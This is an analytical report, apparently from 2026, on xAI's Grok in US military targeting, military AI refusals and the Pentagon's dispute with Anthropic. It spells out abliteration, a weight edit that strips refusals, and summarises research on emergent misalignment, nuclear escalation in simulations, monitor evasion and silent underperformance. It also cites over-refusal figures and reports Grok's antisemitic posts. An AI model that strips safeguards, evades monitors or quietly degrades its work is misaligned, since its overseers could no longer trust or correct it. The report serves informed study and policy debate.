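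So Stanley credited Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making the work more efficient. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report, makes the same distinction. But the Justice Department wrote in the motion accompanying his statement that the military Grok itself had "enabled" the strikes, according to a press extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Debrief goes further and says that Grok fired the missiles, which Stanley's sentence doesn't support.

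A rate of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Many people were working at once, so we can't tell from this rate how much attention each target got. We also can't tell what Grok contributed. A language model could have summarised intelligence reports, sorted a list of targets or recommended which to strike first, and these tasks carry very different risks. Stanley listed "targeting" among the missions the model supports, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment.

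One reason to doubt that Grok's part was large is that the military was also using Claude. The government ended its contracts with Anthropic at the end of February, the month the war began, but had to acknowledge in March that the military was still using Claude in the war. Depending on when the 96 hours fell, Maven's users may have been working with both models.

The other reason is Stanley's own account a month earlier, in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee in May. He credited Maven and a data system called the War Data Platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, and didn't mention Grok. His figures for the time saved also varied. He wrote that targeting had shrunk "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that synchronising it had gone from weeks to hours. He may have been measuring different things, but without definitions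 neither figure is much use for measuring what AI added.

The strikes also have critics. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, cited by The Debrief, wrote for the Lieber Institute at West Point that figures of as many as 1,700 civilian deaths by May cast doubt on claims that AI makes war more precise. They were writing about AI targeting in general, and no public evidence links any of those deaths to Grok.

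### Why Stanley was in court

Stanley gave his statement in a case about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over a gas-fired power plant near the Tennessee-Mississippi border that supplies xAI's data centres. The NAACP alleges that xAI ran at least 57 turbines without permits. xAI says the rules don't apply because the turbines are temporary and mobile.

The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Grok was one of only four advanced models fit for national security work and one of three suitable for Secret and Top Secret networks (Kanu, 2026, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*). This gave Stanley's department a reason to stress Grok's importance in June that it hadn't had in May. His sworn statement is good evidence that Grok was running in Maven, but weaker evidence of how much Grok mattered there.

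The case also shows how SpaceX benefits from having a military customer. Switching off the turbines probably wouldn't stop the copy of Grok inside Maven, because classified networks have their own computers. But it could slow the training of later versions, and on that basis the government is defending a power plant that mostly serves a commercial business.

Military use can also endanger civilian infrastructure. Stanley told Congress that Iran had retaliated early in the war by attacking commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles. Russia had only threatened commercial satellites over Ukraine in 2022. A company that trains its civilian and military models in the same building could expose that building to similar attacks.

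### How the military's Grok differs from the public's

Stanley's word "derivatives" implies that xAI started from its commercial models and changed them, but doesn't specify how. xAI's phrase "government-optimized" is no more specific. Neither xAI's announcement nor the Pentagon's release describes any changes to what Grok refuses or to the classifiers around it, and neither gives results from safety tests. Anthropic at least disclosed that Claude Gov is a fine-tuned model that refuses less.

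Hegseth's remark about models that won't fight wars suggests that he expected Grok to have fewer limits on military use. It could have fewer limits because xAI retrained it for the military, because the public version already refuses few military questions, or because xAI accepted looser contract terms. Only retraining would make the government version a different model from the public one.

The government may also have more than one version of Grok. The one on GenAI.mil handles office work and the one in Maven supports targeting, but it isn't clear whether they share the same weights.

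xAI has announced only one specific addition, data from X. It promised Pentagon users "unique access to real-time global insights" from the network. Posts on X can reveal an explosion or a troop movement before any official report does, but an enemy could also flood the network with false sightings to try to mislead analysts. The Pentagon did not include X in the features it listed in August.

There is little evidence of how well Grok performs. According to Vincent, Emil Michael said in September that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no figures, and he was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. Grok's speed may come from better computers or a smaller model, so it is weak evidence of how good the answers were.

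### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than a week before news of the Pentagon contract, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Adolf Hitler. Israel National News' *Grok for government* was among the reports that connected the two events. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned the contract in a letter to Hegseth. She cited Grok's record of offensive and false answers and asked whether Musk's role in the government had given his company an unfair advantage.

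xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said that a change to the instructions around the chatbot had caused the behaviour, not the underlying model, and that the faulty instructions had been live for about 16 hours. They had made Grok more likely to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The Pentagon kept the contract and went on to give Grok a wider role.

If xAI's explanation is right, it partly supports the Pentagon's decision, because a government version has its own standing instructions and doesn't answer strangers in public. But the explanation also means that a few lines of text drastically changed Grok's behaviour, and that xAI didn't catch the problem before users did. A military buyer would want to know who can edit those lines, and who tests the result before an analyst relies on it. The promised feed from X adds to the concern, because Grok had echoed posts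 on X.

### Is there a rule about weapons?

Musk keeps Starlink for civilian or defensive use and leaves offensive action to Starshield. Grok seems at first to follow a similar pattern, since the public gets a chatbot and the military gets a version that supports air strikes.

The two pairs of products have different rules, however. In 2025 xAI's public usage policy banned using Grok to cause serious harm to human life or to develop chemical or biological weapons. It didn't distinguish attack from defence. For the military, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" wording, according to Michael, so the main limit is the law. A drone crew defending Kyiv would be within Musk's rule for Starlink but could break xAI's policy by asking the public version of Grok to help it hit a Russian pilot.

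The Starshield name doesn't mark the boundary either. The Pentagon gave that name to the office version on GenAI.mil, which helps with supply chains, while Stanley used the name "Grok Gov Model" for the model involved in targeting.

Musk also justifies offensive use of Starshield on the grounds that the government, not SpaceX, controls it. No public document shows that the government owns Grok's weights or decides how SpaceX trains them. If it doesn't, SpaceX is a commercial company whose own product helps with offensive strikes, which Musk said would be inappropriate for Starlink.

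### Buying both from one company

Michael said in September that relying only on Anthropic had been a mistake, and that the Pentagon now wanted several models because the leading one changes every month. Adding Grok gives the Pentagon another model, but also makes it more dependent on SpaceX, which already supplies the Pentagon's satellite links and many of its launches.

A dispute about one product could spread to the others. In June 2025, when Trump and Musk fell out over a spending bill, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. Musk suggested in response that he would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station (Fortune, 2025). Neither man carried out his threat. The Pentagon could replace Grok with another model on the same portal, but it would have to consider how SpaceX might respond in the businesses where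 the company has no real competitor.

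## What happens to a model's behaviour when it is trained to refuse less?

A model trained to refuse less answers more questions, but some of its answers may get worse, and its behaviour may change on subjects the training did not cover. Researchers have measured these effects in public and experimental models, but none of the experiments below used a model running on a classified network.

### The case for fewer refusals

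Soldiers often have ordinary reasons to ask alarming questions. An engineer clearing a road, for example, needs to know how insurgents hide bombs beside it. A refusal delays them. It may also lead them to use a less secure model, or to disguise their questions, which would make real misuse harder to spot.

EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models, tried to measure how often models refuse soldiers' questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The company wanted questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model would probably refuse, and it tested 31 public models on them.

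Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second AI model classified the response as a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a "deflection" (a vague answer or a change of subject). The company counted blank responses separately because a filter outside the model had probably caused them.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
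| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

Settings also affected how often the model answered. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off, but only 16.6% with it on. The Pentagon's version of Grok offers a similar choice, though outsiders don't know whether it affects refusals.

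The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so the test can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate is therefore not an estimate of how often it would have refused soldiers' questions in general. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result. It has published only one of its three question sets, and an AI model wrote that one, so outsiders can't judge whether the veterans' questions were as legitimate as the company says. Developers have since replaced most of the leading models in the test.

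In a second test, by contrast, models rarely refused. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn three American military sources (the law of war, the rules of engagement and the ethics regulations) into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. One question is about when an attack may go ahead if it will probably kill 15 civilians. Of the 21 models tested, the one that refused most often declined only nine questions, or 1.7%.

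GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of those in ARMOR 2025, probably because Johns and colleagues asked which rule applies and removed violent wording, while EdgeRunner looked for questions that sound dangerous. Refusals may therefore rarely affect a military lawyer but constantly obstruct a bomb-disposal team. Measuring how often soldiers in general encounter them would require a random sample of real requests, which neither group had.

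ARMOR 2025 also shows why answering everything is a poor goal. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, refused nothing and got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, and a refusal is safer than a wrong answer about the law of war. The best models scored about 95%, but even they did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

### What it costs to remove refusals

EdgeRunner then tried to remove refusals from its own model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a military model that can run on a portable device with no network connection. The company had made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Both models answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, so teaching the model about military work had not reduced its refusals.

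The company used a three-step method called abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly instead of training the model on new examples. It relies on the finding that a model's internal activity differs in a fairly consistent way when the model is about to refuse.

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the lists of numbers it computes internally while reading them.
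2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, *r*, is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to refusing.
3. Scale *r* to length one, and change each relevant table of weights *W* to *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. This deletes the part of the table's output that points along *r*.

For example, if a table's output were (3, 4) and *r* were (1, 0), the new output would be (0, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers instead of two. EdgeRunner used software that tried 10,000 combinations of edit strengths for different layers of the model.

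| Strength of the edit | Veterans' questions answered | Change in military test scores | Change in general test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderate | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Strongest | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing the last third of the refusals harmed the model's performance much more than removing the first two-thirds. Even the moderate edit lowered the model's score by 13% on a test of whether it repeats popular misconceptions.

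The losses were also uneven. At one setting, scores on one set of questions for combat medics barely changed, while scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16%. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for a pattern in the new mistakes and found none. The model's reasoning was as long as before but "simply wrong more often", so a mechanic reading it would see no sign that an answer was wrong.

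EdgeRunner concludes that a military model should never learn these refusals. It would leave them out of the later stages of training but keep other safety behaviour that doesn't interfere with a mission. That may well work better than editing a finished model, but it requires much more control over training than a customer gets by downloading an open-weight model.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals and similar safeguards that a model learns in safety training, even when the user doesn't intend it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give hostile and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". "Misalignment" is behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended,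 and "emergent" means that it appears in areas the training didn't cover.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code doesn't by itself explain the effect. The apparent reason for writing the insecure code also mattered. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't become misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for it for teaching purposes, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

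One interpretation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give the answers in its training data. If those answers slip flaws into a customer's program without mentioning them, the model would learn to act like an untrustworthy assistant in other situations too. It would not learn this from answers that give a teacher flawed code on request.

If this is right, a developer could train a government version on weapons questions in which the user is plainly a soldier and the answer follows military doctrine, and the model would be unlikely to become hostile elsewhere. But the teaching comparison has held up less well than the rest of the experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which models trained on the teaching version still behaved measurably worse than models without the extra training. In the paper's own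 experiments, neither version was consistently worse than the other. A legitimate context probably reduces the risk without eliminating it.

### When the effect appears

Other researchers have reproduced the main result in large commercial models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4o trained on insecure code got worse on all six tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and misalignment on a general test rose by 13.4 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the effects of training on secure and insecure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from China. Training on insecure code made all four less aligned.

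The effect is much less reliable in open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 such models, mostly the largest. Dickson found rates well below 1%, though these were about ten times the rates in the unmodified models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between size and misalignment. The rise in deception was particularly consistent, and every model became less coherent. A model with a low overall score could still show a large change in one kind of behaviour. However, the study trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

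More worrying for a government buyer, the open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that were best aligned at the start tended to deteriorate most, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper cautions that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. But if the pattern holds for commercial models, a good safety record before retraining would be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

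Some of the published results may also be artefacts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost instantly. Most of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Their experiments suggest that the effect exists but depends heavily on details that have little to do with good or bad intentions.

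### Can a careful developer avoid it?

Bad training data is the most obvious cause, and a developer can check for it. Nobody would train a military model on insecure code or wrong medical advice on purpose. When training a model to refuse less, however, the developer deliberately rewards answers it previously taught the model to withhold.

The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal tests, meaning one trained to help without the usual refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this version sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Further training on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. The researchers judged that the behaviour probably came from the helpful-only training.

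This is one model, and OpenAI describes its misalignment as mild. A company would presumably take more care with a product for customers than with an internal tool. But this case is more relevant to military models than the case of the model trained on insecure code, because nobody set out to train this one on bad behaviour.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a small number of correct examples could suppress the effect, even if they came from a different field than the bad ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified internal features associated with misalignment and stopped the model from strengthening them during training. This cut misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task it was learning, but the misalignment could return with prolonged training, apparently through other features.

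Training less might also help, as the title of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* implies, but the model may then learn its task less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned its narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. A developer might have to accept a few more refusals to get a model that otherwise behaves well.

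Further training meant to correct misalignment can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions only about 0.1% of the time. But when the researchers added standing instructions about coding, which resembled the original training data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were misaligned.

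For a military model, the equivalent trigger could be the format of an intelligence report or a list of targets. A developer that tests the model with ordinary conversation might miss the problem, even though analysts would use the model almost entirely with documents that bring it back. The developer therefore needs to test the model on tasks that resemble the analysts' work, which is difficult if that work is secret.

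These experiments give a developer reason to test a government version again from scratch, including on subjects unrelated to the retraining. They are not evidence that Claude Gov, which Anthropic says refuses less, has become misaligned. Most of them used cruder training than a leading developer would use, and several used bad data on purpose. A careful developer can filter its examples, set them in a legitimate context, stop training early and test widely.

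### Simulated crises

Misalignment in a military model would be most dangerous if it affected advice about war. Researchers have studied such advice by putting models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of models with and without safety training.

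In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Four of the five models had safety training, while GPT-4-Base had only learned to predict text. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." When the simulation began without a conflict, about 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2.

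This comparison exaggerates the effect of safety training. GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, so some of its choices may have been closer to rambling than to aggression. GPT-3.5 had safety training but escalated slightly more than GPT-4-Base by the study's overall measure. A government version that refuses less would keep most of its other training, so it would resemble GPT-4 much more than GPT-4-Base.

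Newer models can be aggressive without special retraining. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model made a concession, even when losing.

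GPT-5.2 was more restrained in games without a deadline, where it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Even then it never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. Payne suspects that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate but still willing to, though he can't prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. The games with deadlines also used different stories, which may account for part of the change.

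A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models for advice instead of letting them play. It collected about 380,000 answers across 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

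The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not discover. Nuclear options were about three times as common when the model was advising North Korea as when it was advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual policies.

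Refusals rarely prevented such recommendations. GLM, the model that most often failed to give a valid answer, refused outright only five times in about 47,500 attempts. How researchers frame a request also affects whether models refuse. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

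A model's refusals and its strategic judgement seem to be largely separate. Removing the refusals might leave its advice about war largely unchanged, since civilian models already give such advice to anyone who asks in the right form. It might also make the advice worse through the kind of spillover that Betley and colleagues found. To find out, researchers would have to run one model through the same crises before and after retraining, and none of these simulations included that comparison.

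The advice itself may be easier to influence than these results suggest. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's simulation with a small Mistral model that had little safety training. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 added words, to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its escalation score by 57% and its nuclear attacks to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%.

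This is encouraging, because a government can write such an instruction itself. But the simulation didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a model that always backs down is of little use to a military. The wording of a request can also make a model more aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. Every model, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least aggressive in the study, became more coercive when the researchers presented the dispute as a real opportunity to acquire territory.

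### Worse work without a refusal

When a model refuses a task, the user at least knows that it won't help. If its training discourages a task, a model could also do the work badly without saying so, and the user might not notice.

One way to catch this is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade such monitors, though mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. The company saw no sign that they hid their reasoning in ordinary text on unrelated subjects.

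OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its GPT-5.6 Sol model to break security and safety restrictions. That is reassuring about open violations, but a model can do poor work without breaking any restriction.

Quiet underperformance would matter under a contract that allows any lawful use, because the model's training may still discourage some of the uses the contract permits. Suppose the Pentagon asks such a model to plan the bulk collection of public data about people. An open refusal would cause a delay, but officials could argue about it or use another model. If the developer has trained away only the refusal, it may have removed the one visible sign of the problem, and the model may produce a subtly flawed plan that causes a failure nobody traces back to it.

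EdgeRunner's test would probably miss this. Its software looks for phrases like "I can't" and counts any response without one as an answer, however poor. The rise from 3.0% to 69.5% therefore shows that the edited model declined far fewer of the veterans' questions, but not that it answered them well.

OpenAI's findings are about models evading monitors, mostly when instructed to, so they are not evidence that a model would quietly do worse work on military tasks. Researchers could test for this by giving a government version of a model the same logistics problem twice, once to deliver food after an earthquake and once to deliver ammunition for an offensive, and comparing the quality of the plans.

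## Who decides what the military may do with an AI model?

A contract determines what soldiers may use an AI model for, although training affects what the model will do for them. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to move all its AI suppliers to "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the designation was legal.

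### Three ways to set the rules

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's ordinary usage policy also applies to the state. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on these terms. An agency that buys a civilian product also gets limits designed for civilians, which can cause problems even when both sides act in good faith. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

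A developer can also negotiate exceptions for particular agencies, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's involvement. Such exceptions let a supplier permit many military uses while still banning a few, but someone has to foresee and negotiate each use, which was Emil Michael's complaint about the drone swarm.

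A supplier can decline to sell to the military, but once it signs a contract allowing "any lawful use", it has no say over how the military uses its model within the law. The model might still refuse some lawful requests, unless the contract also requires the supplier to change that.

### How the quarrel began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, which were already in the terms the Pentagon was working under.

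Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Michael. He wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company didn't think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

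Anthropic's attempt at flexibility made things worse. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael's worry was still reasonable, because an officer with minutes to act can't wait for an executive to answer the phone, and a company that can waive a limit by phone does have a kind of approval role.

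On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude. Michael weakened his own case by writing in his memo that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, and he didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. But a military that depends on a supplier's software has some reason to be nervous when the supplier asks questions about an operation.

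Six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, he told officials to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic, but the strategy made a compromise in their dispute harder because an exception for Anthropic would now be an exception to department policy.

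### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military needs it.

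Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, stopped using Claude within days. But Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

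### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might interfere with its technology, but Congress worded them differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
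| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), and in August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the Pentagon had broken the procurement law, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and violated its right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism.

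Lin's main reason was that the government's conduct didn't match its stated fear of sabotage. It had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation and discussed using Mythos in sensitive work. The Pentagon's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. By the time of the ruling, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the only objection specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon didn't trust the company, partly because of what the company had told the press.

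Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. If it had simply let the contract end and bought another company's model, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and didn't want judges to manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

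### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On the judges' reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating a product to deny the military one of its functions, even if the company's reasons are noble.

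In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas then gave two reasons to think the risk was real: Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and the disagreement over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Both reasons are weaker than they sound. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC's trouble, but that involved the commercial model, which Anthropic hadn't adapted for government work. Anthropic also denied objecting to the operation. But courts usually give the military considerable latitude on national security, and the majority only had to find the Pentagon's conclusion reasonable.

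The law also requires the Pentagon to consider whether a less drastic measure would be enough. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. It held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company presented its arguments later and the Pentagon rejected them.

On free speech, the majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas calls the dispute essentially contractual in this part of the ruling, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces.

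Lin and Katsas may each be right about a different part of the government's response. The refused term is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a poor one for why Hegseth told every defence contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, which would not make Claude more useful to soldiers. Lin struck down that wider ban. The appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

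### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. Congress put "manipulate" in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took the word to mean deliberate subversion through deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

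Her warning is persuasive, because the majority's definition could cover many suppliers. For example, a company that makes its mapping software stop working when the licence expires also arranges its product to deny a function. The text gives the majority's reading some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law has "an adversary". But a law can apply to any person who commits sabotage without treating every licence condition as sabotage.

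In a related criticism, Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

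In August the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, Anthropic has won against one designation but remains subject to the other. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in defence work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

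### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the agreement included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". The Intercept (2026) noted that the public had to take this largely on trust. OpenAI later listed a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

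The wording of OpenAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon did not accept the two limits Anthropic had insisted on. Accepting them from OpenAI would be hard to explain, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over them the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause under which the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety procedures. The next sentence prohibits using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons.

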